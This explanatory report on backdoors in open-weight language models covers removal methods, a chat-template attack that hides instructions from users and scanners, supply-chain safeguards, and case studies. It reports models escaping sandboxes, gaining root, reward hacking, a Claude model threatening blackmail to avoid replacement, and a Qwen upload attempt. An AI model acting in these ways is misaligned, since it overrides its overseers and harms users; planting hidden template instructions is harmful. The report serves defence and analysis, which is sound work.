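*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing one backdoor affects others with different payloads. The researchers used six models of 1 to 8 billion weights, each with up to eight backdoors. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, put it in capitals or lower case, or produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The researchers trained each model to ignore one trigger and measured how it responded to the others.

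In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the case-changing backdoors also suppressed the French backdoor, but removing "BOB" left it almost intact. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly, and their activation rates stayed close to 100% when the researchers removed backdoors of other types.

To explain the pattern, the researchers compared how two removals changed the model. Let $d_\ell^{\text{fr}}$ be the average change that removing the French backdoor made to the output of component $\ell$, on text containing the French trigger. Let $d_\ell^{\text{de}}$ be the change that removing the German backdoor made on the same text. The distance between the two removals is

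$$\text{distance} = \sum_\ell \left| d_\ell^{\text{de}} - d_\ell^{\text{fr}} \right|$$

As the German removal proceeded, this distance shrank. The French backdoor stayed active until the distance fell below a certain level, then quickly stopped working. Across all the backdoors in this model, the rank correlation between the distance and the remaining activation rate averaged 0.93. An adopter can't use this as a test, though, because computing the distance requires the unknown trigger and a model from which somebody has already removed the backdoor.

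The triggers all had the same form, which may explain part of the result, since a model could learn to ignore any three odd words in a row. When the researchers replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. Removal barely changed scores on standard tests, but the training that planted the backdoors had lowered one Qwen model's score on a general-knowledge test from 74.7 to 70.0. Bouger and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra training on web text, which an adopter planting its own backdoors would also need.

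A result from the 8-billion-weight Gaperon model is relevant to actual attacks. Removing either its French or its German trigger also removed the other. The Gaperon models learned both triggers during original training, so the effect isn't limited to backdoors added at the end.

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) claims to remove backdoors without knowledge of the payload. The method trains the suspect model on harmless extra material, such as science questions, then makes it unlearn that material by pushing its internal signals for it in the opposite direction. The backdoors' activation rates fell from 93–99% to about 1%, compared with 13–27% after an earlier method that used artificial triggers. The models' perplexity on children's stories, a measure of how badly they predict text, rose by 11–25%.

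There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The paper's text describes Qwen and Llama models with about 1 billion weights, but the results table lists 7 and 8 billion. The full procedure also starts with a detection step that needs a clean model for comparison. Finally, the researchers count the survival of the model's watermark as a success. They describe a watermark as a secret trigger with a licensing message as its payload, which makes it very similar to a backdoor. Cleaning that leaves the watermark in place might also leave other hidden behaviours of this kind.

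### Pruning neurons

Another approach is to weaken the neurons that carry the backdoor's effect. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes DeCNIP, which first searches for short strings that make the model respond to harmful requests as it would to harmless ones. It then looks for neurons whose activity changes sharply when such a string is present, and multiplies their weights by a small number. This number is 0.01 in the paper's settings, although the text also gives 0.1 as the default.

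The method finds mostly gibberish strings unrelated to the planted trigger, much as Hughes and colleagues' gradient search did. Pruning still worked on the planted triggers. Across five models with 7 to 9 billion weights, changing about 0.1% of the neurons cut the triggers' average activation rate from 65% to 2.5%, and the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance. The worst case was Llama-2-7B, where the rate fell from 82% to 10%. On a 70-billion-weight model, it fell from 57% to 7%.

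All the triggers were fixed strings such as "BadMagic" or "Current year: 2024", and the payload was always compliance with harmful requests. The search kept a string only if it worked at least 90% as well as the planted trigger. This helped the defender, because an adopter would not know how well that trigger worked.

| Method | Weights in the models | Triggers | Activation rate before and after | Ordinary ability |
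| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dummy backdoor (Iwahana and colleagues) | 7 to 8 billion | Random string, style, sentence structure | 55–93% to 0–7% | Little change, except a fall of about a tenth in Mistral |
| Unlearning one known trigger (Bouger and colleagues) | 1 to 8 billion | Three unusual words | From near 100% to near 0% for some payloads, almost no change for others | Little change from removal itself |
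| Adding and unlearning harmless data (Rachapudi and colleagues) | Unclear, up to 8 billion | Typos, repeated words, phrases, patterns | 93–99% to about 1% | Perplexity up 11–25% |
| Pruning (*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*) | 7 to 9 billion, and one of 70 billion | Fixed strings | 65% to 2.5% on average, 57% to 7% in the largest model | About 97% kept |

None of these experiments included a developer who had prepared for attempts to remove the backdoor. Such a developer could run the published methods on its own model and keep a version whose backdoor survived. The payloads were also simple, and nobody has shown that these methods remove a secret loyalty that a model can act on in many different ways. The methods take little enough compute for an adopter to try on a small model, but the adopter should not assume that the resulting model is free of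 backdoors.

### What the adopter's own fine-tuning achieves

Ordinary fine-tuning is a much weaker remedy. Bouger and colleagues trained their models on only clean text, about 84 million word fragments of it. The backdoors remained active because the clean text did not contain the triggers.

Training the model to refuse harmful requests does more against a backdoor that removes refusals, but the effect varies widely with the trigger and the model. In Iwahana and colleagues' tests on a Llama model, it reduced the activation rate from 84% to 58% when the trigger was a random string, from 93% to 88% when it was Shakespearean style, and from 78% to 24% when it was a sentence structure. In the pruning study, similar training left activation rates above 50% in two Llama models but below 4% in two Qwen models and a Gemma model, so success on one model doesn't show that the training will work on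 another.

Quantizing the model does not reliably help either. With the Llama model's weights stored in 4 bits, the random string still activated the backdoor 83% of the time.

An adopter could test whether its usual fine-tuning removes backdoors by planting a harmless one in a spare copy of the model, fine-tuning that copy, and checking whether the backdoor still works. If it does, an unknown backdoor may well survive too. Its disappearance would be only weak evidence that fine-tuning removes an unknown backdoor, which may have a different payload or have been trained much more extensively.

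### Removing a backdoor's effect without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues compare their approach to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The addition program described earlier shows the basic idea. The user asks it random questions instead of the real one.

The same idea works for a model that predicts numbers, if the correct answer is a linear function of the input. In the simplest case,

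$$f(x) = f(u) + f(x - u)$$

for any $u$. Suppose an attacker has corrupted the model's answer to one particular input $x$. The user picks $u$ at random, asks the model about $u$ and $x - u$, and adds the results. After many repetitions, a few corrupted answers have little influence. The difficult part is choosing random inputs that each look like ordinary ones, because the model is only known to be accurate on those.

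The method queries the model on inputs scattered over everything it normally receives, which is why it does better than randomized smoothing, an older defence that uses many inputs close to $x$. An attacker can corrupt the model's outputs on all the inputs near $x$ without noticeably lowering its average accuracy, but can't do the same across the wider range.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove guarantees for linear functions, polynomials, and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The defender can produce a whole clean model for the yes-or-no functions, but corrects one answer at a time for linear functions and polynomials.

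The method is useful only if the correct answers come close to a function with a known structure of this kind, the suspect model is accurate on most inputs, and correcting it takes fewer resources than training a new model. The guarantee's great strength is that it makes no assumption about how the attacker built the model. But nobody has found a comparable structure in the correct answers to requests such as "repair this web server", so the method cannot yet be used on general language models.

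### Safeguards for a backdoor that stays

Since removal is uncertain, an adopter should arrange its systems so that a backdoored model can do little harm. The main measures are ordinary security practices that don't depend on what the trigger is.

| Safeguard | A payload it stops | A payload it does not stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking outbound connections | Sending passwords to an unknown address | Adding a weakness to the company's code |
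| Giving the agent few permissions | Reading credentials that its account cannot open | Sabotaging the files it is supposed to edit |
| Scanning generated code | Inserting a common, recognisable weakness | Leaving out a check that only this product needs |
| Keeping logs | Repeated theft, once somebody has found the first case | Slanted advice that looks reasonable each time |
| Comparing unrelated models | Favouring one supplier in close decisions | A preference that both models share |

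An adopter can run an agent on a machine that is allowed to connect only to a short list of addresses. The upload in Goldberg's demonstration would then fail, as would the download of an outside script in Microsoft's Lazarus test. The list has to be specific, because an agent that can reach a public code-hosting site or a general cloud storage service could send data to somebody else's account there. Many agents also need to install software packages, which the adopter can copy to an internal server so that the agent doesn't need the public internet.

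Least privilege means giving the agent only the access that its current task requires. An agent that fixes bugs needs to read the code and propose changes, but it doesn't need the password for the customer database or permission to release the product. Any credentials it does need should expire after the task. With these limits, a payload that steals passwords could take only those the agent holds. Least privilege would not stop Mada's models from adding a line to the kernel, because their task required editing the code.

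Code scanners look for known patterns, such as a database command built from unchecked user input. They would probably catch a crude version of the weaknesses that the *Sleeper Agents* models inserted, but would probably miss a function that lets any employee open any customer's file, because their patterns don't specify who is supposed to have access. A person who knows the product needs to review such changes and ask why each new line is there. The coding agent should not be able to change the scanner's settings or approve its own work.

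Logs let an adopter find what caused an odd session and which other sessions the same cause affected, though they don't prevent anything on their own. The log should contain the complete text that reached the model, the settings, the memory files and every command. The adopter should store it where the agent cannot edit it. These logs contain confidential material, so they also need protection.

Comparing models is the only measure in the table that addresses slanted advice. It requires a second set of model calls and some human review. If a company makes 1,000 supplier comparisons a month and two models disagree on 10% of them, someone has to review 100 cases, most of them innocent. The company could use the second model only for expensive decisions. It also has to check that the two models do not share an origin.

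### An attack that leaves the weights alone

Dummy backdoors, unlearning and pruning change only the weights, so they would leave a backdoor in the chat template untouched. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* (ICLR 2026) shows that an attacker can plant one without training anything. The paper covers 18 models from seven families. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figures and adds tests on agents.

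A template is a small program that runs each time the model receives a message. It can contain conditions, which developers use for legitimate purposes such as formatting tool calls. An attacker adds one more condition. If $T(m)$ is the text that the original template produces from a conversation $m$, the altered template produces

$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi + T(m) & \text{if the last user message contains } \tau \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

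Here $\tau$ is the trigger and $\pi$ is a hidden instruction. In a harmless version, $\tau$ could be "copper kettle" and $\pi$ "Answer in French." The user never sees the instruction, but the model receives it before the adopter's own system prompt and follows it like any other. The change takes fewer than ten lines.

With the trigger present, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In another version of the attack, the models inserted a web address chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, their performance did not measurably change. Fogel and colleagues also ran 3,868 agent tasks, in which the attack got past every tested defence against malicious instructions. Those defences examine what users and tools send, but the attack's instruction comes from the template. The altered files also passed all the automated security scans on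 Hugging Face. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that places the instruction after the system prompt.

A model that follows instructions well will also follow hidden ones well, so better models may be more exposed. Running the template in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, doesn't block the hidden instruction, because the instruction is ordinary text. The sandbox does stop a template from running malicious code on the machine, which researchers found was possible in one popular program in 2024.

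Fogel and colleagues call this attack surface "currently undefended", which is fair for the platform, but a careful adopter has some defences. It can compare the template with the developer's original, or use the original instead. If it logs the text after the template has run, it can also search those logs for instructions that nobody in the company wrote.

Hugging Face could make this easier by publishing a list of reviewed templates and flagging any file whose template is not on it. In April 2026 it hosted more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, the usual format for quantized models, but Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates among them. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 520 hours.

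### Where the files came from

The template attack depends on someone altering the package between the developer and the adopter. The developer can guard against this by digitally signing the whole package, including the weights, template and loading code. If anyone then changes any part of it, the adopter's signature check fails. The check can't detect a backdoor that the developer planted before signing.

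Quantized copies need a different solution because they differ from the signed original. An adopter with suitable machines can download and check the original, then do the quantization itself. An adopter that uses somebody else's copy should at least know who made the copy, from which original and with what software. Ordinary software has standards for recording this information, such as SLSA, which traces a program cryptographically from its source to its release. According to Fogel and colleagues, open-weight models have no equivalent guarantee for templates.

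A model file saved in Pickle, an older Python format, can run commands as soon as someone opens it. Safetensors, a newer format, stores the weights as plain data and cannot do this. Adopters should prefer formats like Safetensors and refuse to run loading code from sources they don't trust. These precautions protect the computer from malicious files, but they have no effect on a backdoor trained into the weights.

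### What developers could disclose

An adopter who worries about the developer needs evidence about the training itself. The developer could provide three kinds, each more expensive than the last.

The developer could publish the training data. Outsiders could then search it for suspicious pairings and screen it with another model. At ten cents per million word fragments, having a small model read ten trillion would cost $1 million, which a government or a group of large adopters could afford. Publication would also expose the developer to copyright claims, reveal personal information and give away a commercial secret. Reading the data would not reliably reveal subliminal learning or an inductive backdoor, and it would not show whether the developer had also trained on other data.

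Training records would help to answer that question. They include the code, the order of the data, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. An auditor can start from one checkpoint, train on the data listed for the next interval, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. This is much cheaper than repeating the whole run. If a share $s$ of the intervals involved undisclosed data and the auditor repeats $k$ of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is about

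$$1 - (1 - s)^k$$

Repeating 50 of 1,000 intervals would take about 5% of the original computing. It would have a 99.5% chance of exposing tampering that affected 100 intervals, but only a 5% chance if the tampering affected one. Since a short period of fine-tuning can plant a backdoor, the auditor should repeat all of the final stages, which are usually much shorter than the original training.

Storing checkpoints is a manageable expense. One checkpoint of a model with 125 billion weights takes about 250 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and several times as much if it includes the extra numbers needed to resume training. A thousand checkpoints would need at least 250 terabytes.

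Even complete records need careful interpretation. The POTS method looks for backdoors by briefly training successive checkpoints on clean data and comparing how their weights change. Rachapudi and colleagues object that it treats poisoning early in training as normal and misses backdoors added after the original training.

The most demanding option is a reproducible run, in which the developer releases everything an outsider needs to retrain the model from scratch. If the outsider obtained the same weights, this would show that the disclosed data and code alone produced the released model. Retraining would take as much computing as the original run. Reproducing the exact weights is also difficult, because different machines round numbers differently and the small differences grow over a long run. An auditor who allows for such differences has to decide how large they may be, and a developer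 might hide a change within the allowance.

An exact match would still not prove that the model is clean. If the developer had collected poisoned documents by accident, they would be in the disclosed data, and retraining would plant the same backdoor again. A backdoor could also be hidden in the random numbers used at the start of training, as the cryptographic backdoor with the secret direction showed for simple networks. The developer could rule this out by taking those numbers from a public source that it does not control, such as a lottery draw held after it had published the code and data.

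## Suspicious behaviour found in released models

Adopters rarely have the training records that would show where an odd behaviour came from, so they have to judge from the behaviour itself whether somebody planted it. People have publicly asked this about three released models. DeepSeek-R1 wrote weaker code when the prompt mentioned certain groups and places. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload a file to Beijing. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own.

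### Telling a plant from training residue

Four features would suggest that a backdoor was planted: the behaviour appears under a specific condition, its effect is repeatable, it benefits the developer or whoever the developer acts for, and it has no ordinary explanation in training.

| Feature | What a plant would probably look like | What residue would probably look like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Condition | Narrow, and chosen to reach a particular target | Often loose, so that similar inputs also have some effect |
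| Repeatability | High activation rate once the tester knows the condition | Anything from nearly always to almost never |
| Benefit | The developer gains something it can actually use | Any benefit is accidental |
| Training | Normal practice would not teach it | Normal practice could easily teach it |

A behaviour can have some of these features by accident. For example, a date in the year 3846 made a Llama model much less accurate. The condition was very specific, but nobody had planted the effect or gained from it.

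An observation is evidence for a plant only if a plant would make it more likely than residue would. If $E$ is the observation, then

$$\frac{P(\text{plant} \mid E)}{P(\text{residue} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{plant})}{P(\text{residue})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{plant})}{P(E \mid \text{residue})}$$

Suppose an adopter initially thinks a suspicious behaviour is 99 times as likely to be residue as to be planted. It then observes something that is ten times as likely if the behaviour was planted than if it is residue. Its estimate of the chance that the behaviour was planted should rise from 1% to about 9%. If both explanations predict the observation equally well, the estimate should not change, however alarming the observation is.

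A careful developer could also design a backdoor to look like residue, with a low activation rate and a payload that resembles a common mistake. These tests are therefore better at detecting carelessly made backdoors than at showing that a model has none.

### DeepSeek-R1 and code for Tibet

The American security company CrowdStrike tested whether DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, wrote worse code for some customers than for others. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks, such as handling payments or querying a database. The system prompt described the model as a code generator, and most of its 121 versions also described the customer, for example as "a financial institution based in Tibet". CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each version, producing 30,250 answers per model.

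CrowdStrike ran the full model, with 671 billion weights, outside DeepSeek's app and hosted service, so filters in either can't explain the results. Another language model judged how secure each answer was. Checked against a person's scores for 85 of the answers, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases with no added description, and in 27.2% when the code was described as being for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is $(27.2 - 19)/19$, or about 43%. The absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points.

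In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, on the legal site Lawfare, Uren (2025) suspects that CrowdStrike picked an especially bad result. CrowdStrike gives the rate for a control system in Tibet, but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other customers in Tibet. The list of prompt additions strengthens this objection. It contains 13 named organisations, 12 general descriptions of a customer and nine places or groups, counting "none" as an option in the last two lists. Since $12 \times 9 + 13 = 121$, CrowdStrike probably combined every general description with every place or group. If so, it had 12 results for Tibet and published one.

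Choosing one result out of so many matters because each version of the prompt produced only 250 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250, the difference divided by its standard error is

$$\frac{0.272 - 0.19}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.272 \times 0.728}{250} + \dfrac{0.19 \times 0.81}{250}}} \approx 2.2$$

An increase at least this large would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time. Among 120 altered prompts, one or two would probably show such an increase even if the additions had no effect. The calculation is rough because five answers to the same task are not fully independent, but it suggests that the Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself.

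The pattern is better evidence, because chance wouldn't systematically favour subjects that are sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. CrowdStrike says that several additions to the prompt had statistically significant effects, and that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. But it doesn't give the rates for these groups or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. It also doesn't report checking whether the judge scored code more harshly when the code mentioned them.

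CrowdStrike compared R1 with two Western open-weight models, which had 70 billion and 120 billion weights. Uren gives a baseline of 16% for a Western model, so R1 was only slightly worse under normal conditions. CrowdStrike does not publish the Western models' rates with the political additions, which would show whether unusual details in a prompt make any model write worse code. It did test a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and found similar and often stronger biases. This suggests that a broad association passed from R1 to the smaller model through ordinary answers, though a planted behaviour might also have passed on this way.

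In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike gave R1 a prompt that combined several sensitive subjects, including Uyghurs, and asked for a complete web app. The app had a sign-up form, a user database and an administration page, but anyone could open the administration page without logging in. When CrowdStrike repeated the test, every app had severe weaknesses, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws. CrowdStrike describes these as much less severe but gives no figures.

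R1's refusals look more deliberate than its weak code. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases it wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then refused in one line. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek had an obvious reason to train its models to avoid certain subjects. Such refusals are conditional and may well be intentional, but a customer who gets one knows immediately that something is wrong.

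CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. In the best-known experiment, models fine-tuned to write insecure code began giving hostile answers to ordinary questions. CrowdStrike proposes something like the reverse: political training taught R1 to associate certain names with something bad, and this led it to write bad code. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation or a simpler possible one, that learning to refuse some customers also made R1 less thorough when it did help them.

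On the four tests, R1's weak code does not look much like a deliberate backdoor. The condition is fairly specific, but the effect is small and unreliable compared with Mada's models, which added their extra line to every kernel fix. The benefit to an attacker is also doubtful. Weak code on a Uyghur website might help Chinese intelligence, but China governs Tibet and would gain little from insecure control systems there. One of CrowdStrike's examples, for a financial institution in Tibet, was not valid code, so it would have failed before anyone could exploit it. Political training could also plausibly explain the weak code without any intent to plant it.

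Anyone with enough computing power can download R1 and repeat the experiment. CrowdStrike published the list of prompt additions but not the 50 tasks, so another team would have to write its own. New tasks would be a good test, because a real effect should also appear on them. The team should publish the rate for every version of the prompt and run the same versions on Western models.

### Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and the Beijing server

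Cohere's case is harder to judge because it involves a very rare event. The company was running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next through a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's work. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, instead of writing a rule to detect malicious downloads, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to a storage address in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked. The test machine had no internet connection, so no data left it.

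The model had just written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. A model's written reasoning does not reliably predict what it does next, so this is not necessarily deception, even though it looks like it. R1, for example, planned in its reasoning to help Falun Gong and then refused, and CrowdStrike did not need to assume that R1 was lying to explain the refusal.

Cohere says the behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000. A service that handles 10 million agent turns a week might therefore see up to 100 such calls. That estimate is very uncertain if Cohere saw only one upload, because one event in 100,000 calls is compatible with a true rate from about one in 4 million to one in 18,000. The rate also depends on the work, since an agent that never handles downloads may be less likely to write such a command.

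When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule, which is evidence against a reliable trigger in the prompt. If the prompt had contained a trigger that activated 90% of the time, the chance of a clean second run would have been only 10%. A trigger could still have been in something that differed between the runs, such as the output of an earlier command.

#### The steered experiments

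To look for a cause, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own network command several hundred times and let it write the rest. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model wrote 169.254.169.254, the address from which machines on the main American clouds fetch temporary access keys. Constantin reports that Cohere interprets this as an attempt to take credentials. But ordinary programs also use this address to get their own keys, and it is standard in cloud software and security tutorials, so a model trained on a lot of code would have seen it often.

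Cohere then added the option that saves a download to disk, and the model wrote many more web addresses. Some were on Cohere's own watchlist, and the most common of these was an Alibaba file service.

| Completion | Without the save option | With the save option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contains a web address | 4% | 92% |
| Contains a host on Cohere's watchlist | 0.5% | 23% |
| Watchlist hosts as a share of web addresses | About 13% | 25% |

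The bottom row is calculated on the assumption that both reported percentages are shares of all completions. Most of the jump from 0.5% to 23% comes from the rise in web addresses of every kind. The model supplied an address because a download command with a save option needs one. Among the completions with an address, the share on the watchlist only about doubled from 13%, and that 13% is probably based on a handful of completions.

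The Indian Express reports critics' objection that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurred. They are right about what these percentages mean. The chance that the model contacts such a host is

$$P(\text{contact}) = P(\text{command}) \times P(\text{host} \mid \text{command})$$

The steered experiments estimate only the second factor, because Cohere supplied the start of the command. If the second factor is 23% and the overall rate is one in 100,000, the model starts such a command by itself about once in 23,000 calls. The objection does not apply to the original upload, which Cohere says happened without steering, according to IBTimes UK.

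The steered results give some evidence of where the model sends requests when it makes them. These results would be more useful if several other models were given the same opening. If American models often completed it with Amazon or Google addresses, Qwen's preference for Alibaba would look like ordinary familiarity with its developer's systems.

#### The traces and the explanations

After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published the raw records of its tests and a script for reproducing them. The Indian Express reported that one researcher who studied the records concluded that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor to take users' data. That conclusion is reasonable, although a record of inputs and outputs would be unlikely to prove whether the behaviour was intentional.

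Critics suggest that the model learned to save files to Alibaba's cloud while training in simulated workplaces. Such a model might upload a test string to check that storage was working, which is close to what Cohere saw. The Beijing address therefore does little to show whether the behaviour was planted deliberately or left over from training, since an Alibaba address would be expected in either case. It may even count slightly against a deliberate plant, because a developer that wanted to steal data quietly would have good reason to avoid an address that could be traced straight back to it.

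Knowing who controlled the storage address would be better evidence. Customers can rent storage on Alibaba's cloud, so the address could belong to Alibaba, a customer or nobody. If it belonged to nobody, the upload could not have delivered anything.

The upload contained placeholder text and none of the user's data. It could still have been a backdoor's test of the connection before sending anything valuable. The sandbox stopped the model at that point, so nobody knows what it would have done after a successful upload. Cohere or somebody else could find out by running the model from the recorded session against a fake server that accepts the file.

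In a separate test with no network, the model tried to create a disk in the machine's memory, which requires administrator rights. When the system blocked this, the model used a Linux workaround to gain root (administrator) access. This suggests a general habit of working around obstacles, which agent training can easily reward. The behaviour had nothing to do with Beijing and would not benefit Alibaba.

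Cohere has a commercial interest in the story, since it sells rival models to businesses and governments as a "sovereign AI" provider, as CNA notes. Its post, *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, offers advice on protecting a business from untrusted open-weight models. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with Cohere's interpretations, such as that of the cloud address. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the upload happened, since Cohere published its records and said it could not establish intent.

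The story appeared outside Alibaba's business hours, and the company was unavailable for comment. The later account in The Indian Express doesn't include a reply from the company either. Alibaba could help settle the matter by saying who controlled the address and whether its training environments used it.

The evidence favours residue. Nobody has found a specific condition that triggers the behaviour, the effect did not repeat on the same prompt, and it is unclear how Alibaba would benefit. There is also a good ordinary explanation, though no one outside Alibaba has confirmed it.

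### Unsanctioned acts by other developers' models

Models with no known backdoor also do things that their testers did not authorise. The Indian Express quoted Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang as saying that the company had seen "reward hacks", which are ways of earning a good score without doing the task as intended, in its own models' records. He also said that models get creative when trying to break out of their sandboxes.

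OpenAI described a similar episode in its 2024 system card for the o1 model. The model had to break into a test machine and read a secret text, but the machine had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found an exposed control program for the test machines, and used it to start a new copy of the machine that printed the secret. It was pursuing the goal its testers had given it, by a route they had left open by mistake. If a Chinese model had done this on an American company's network, many people would probably have suspected a backdoor.

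In 2025, Anthropic reported a test of its Claude Opus 4 model in a fictional scenario. The emails it was given showed that an engineer was about to replace it with another model and was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options.

The Claude blackmail result has two features expected of a planted backdoor: a specific trigger condition and a high activation rate. But Anthropic gained nothing from the behaviour and published the result itself. The behaviour could plausibly have come from general training on human writing, which includes many stories about blackmail. A tester who checked only the condition and the activation rate would have mistaken it for a backdoor.

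### Grok and Elon Musk's opinions

Of these cases, Grok is the one where it is clearest who would benefit from the behaviour. In July 2025, shortly after xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering political questions. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok's visible record of its work showed that it searched Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel".

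When Willison asked which side "one" should support, instead of which side Grok supported, Grok did not search Musk's posts. He found no instruction to search them in Grok's system prompt, and thought the searches were probably unintended. He guessed that they happened because the model had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI.

xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. It said that when somebody asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and looked for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI changed the system prompt, published the new text, and told the model to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

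The explanation is plausible because it accounts for why the wording of the question mattered. A question about what one should think does not ask for Grok's own view, so the model has no need to find out whose view that is. Users could also see the searches, which someone planting a secret loyalty would probably have hidden. But the explanation comes from the party that benefited, and nobody outside xAI can check it against the training data.

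An instruction in the system prompt also leaves the weights unchanged, so it can stop the searches without removing any underlying preference. In November 2025, Uren described answers from Grok stating that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ. Musk blamed users for manipulating the model with their prompts. The answers show that Grok was still unusually easy to push towards praising its owner, but they may have had a different cause, so they don't show that the July fix failed.

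Kwon and colleagues cite one released model, Grok, in their argument about secret loyalties. Users discovered within days that it was searching for Elon Musk's views, so the case is weak evidence that a developer could plant such a loyalty and keep it hidden.

### Behaviour that comes from the service

A provider's other software can make a hosted model appear to have a backdoor. BOL News' *Chinese AI firm MiniMax faces data security concerns* describes an investigation by HD Moore of the American security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, his team sent AI providers nearly 2 million requests containing private web links and test login details, then watched for anyone using them. A visit to a link that exists only in one request shows that a person or program read that request.

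Links sent through several providers were visited two to three days later from a connection in Singapore, even when the sender had asked the provider not to store the data. This happened when the requests passed through the cloud service of MiniMax, a Chinese developer, but not when other companies ran MiniMax's models themselves. This is strong evidence that the service was responsible, not the model weights.

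MiniMax said its security system had collected the links and opened some of them to check for threats, and that it had since stopped. This would explain many of the visits, but it does not obviously explain why another link appeared weeks later in a chat channel on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging platform, or why devices in Beijing and Shanghai then opened it. According to BOL News, MiniMax did not address that incident in its public statement.

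The same kind of comparison could test Cohere's finding, by running Qwen with different agent software and a different model with Cohere's software. If the uploads occurred with Qwen in either software but not with the other model, that would confirm that the weights were responsible. Because the uploads occur in one call in 100,000, the comparison would need a very large number of runs.

### Confirmed plants

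None of these cases is a confirmed example of a developer planting a harmful backdoor in a released model's weights. Kwon and colleagues argue that the danger is serious, so they had good reason to cite such an example, but the evidence they stress comes from researchers' test models and from Grok.

Some developers have disclosed harmless triggers that they planted in their models, as Inria did with Gaperon. The programmer behind BadSeek released it openly as a demonstration.

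The closest confirmed case of a harmful hidden instruction involved a system prompt. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions on X, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI said that somebody had changed the prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Users noticed the change quickly because it affected conversations that had nothing to do with South Africa.

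No one has confirmed a deliberately planted behaviour in the weights of a released model. Many people use the popular open-weight models and some of them look for problems, so this is some evidence that crude ones are rare. It is much weaker evidence that well-made ones are rare. CrowdStrike varied political descriptions because it already suspected they mattered, and Cohere happened to be watching the network during a rare event. Neither would have found a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase.

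## Foreign and domestic developers compared

A developer is foreign if it answers to a government other than the adopter's own. For a software company in Ohio, a Chinese model is foreign and an American one is domestic, but for companies in Lyon and Pune both are foreign. The Lyon company could choose a domestic model from Mistral, and the Pune company one from Sarvam, but each would have far fewer models to choose from.

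The risk from a foreign developer depends partly on its country. An American government agency has more reason to expect sabotage from China than a French company has to expect it from an ally. But a downloaded model may stay in use for years, and relations between governments can change in that time.

### Motive

A commercial developer has little reason to sabotage its customers, foreign or domestic. It might want its model to favour its own products, probably most of all at home, where it has the most to sell. Governments have stronger motives for theft and sabotage, mostly against other countries. On motive alone, an adopter has more reason to worry about a foreign developer, particularly if the adopter does work that a rival government cares about.

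The best-known precedent is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that many customers considered neutral and that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company and rigged many of its machines so the agencies could read customers' messages. Journalists revealed the full story only in 2020. Democratic governments have therefore been willing to plant backdoors in exported products, and the country where a supplier is based can be a poor guide to who controls it.

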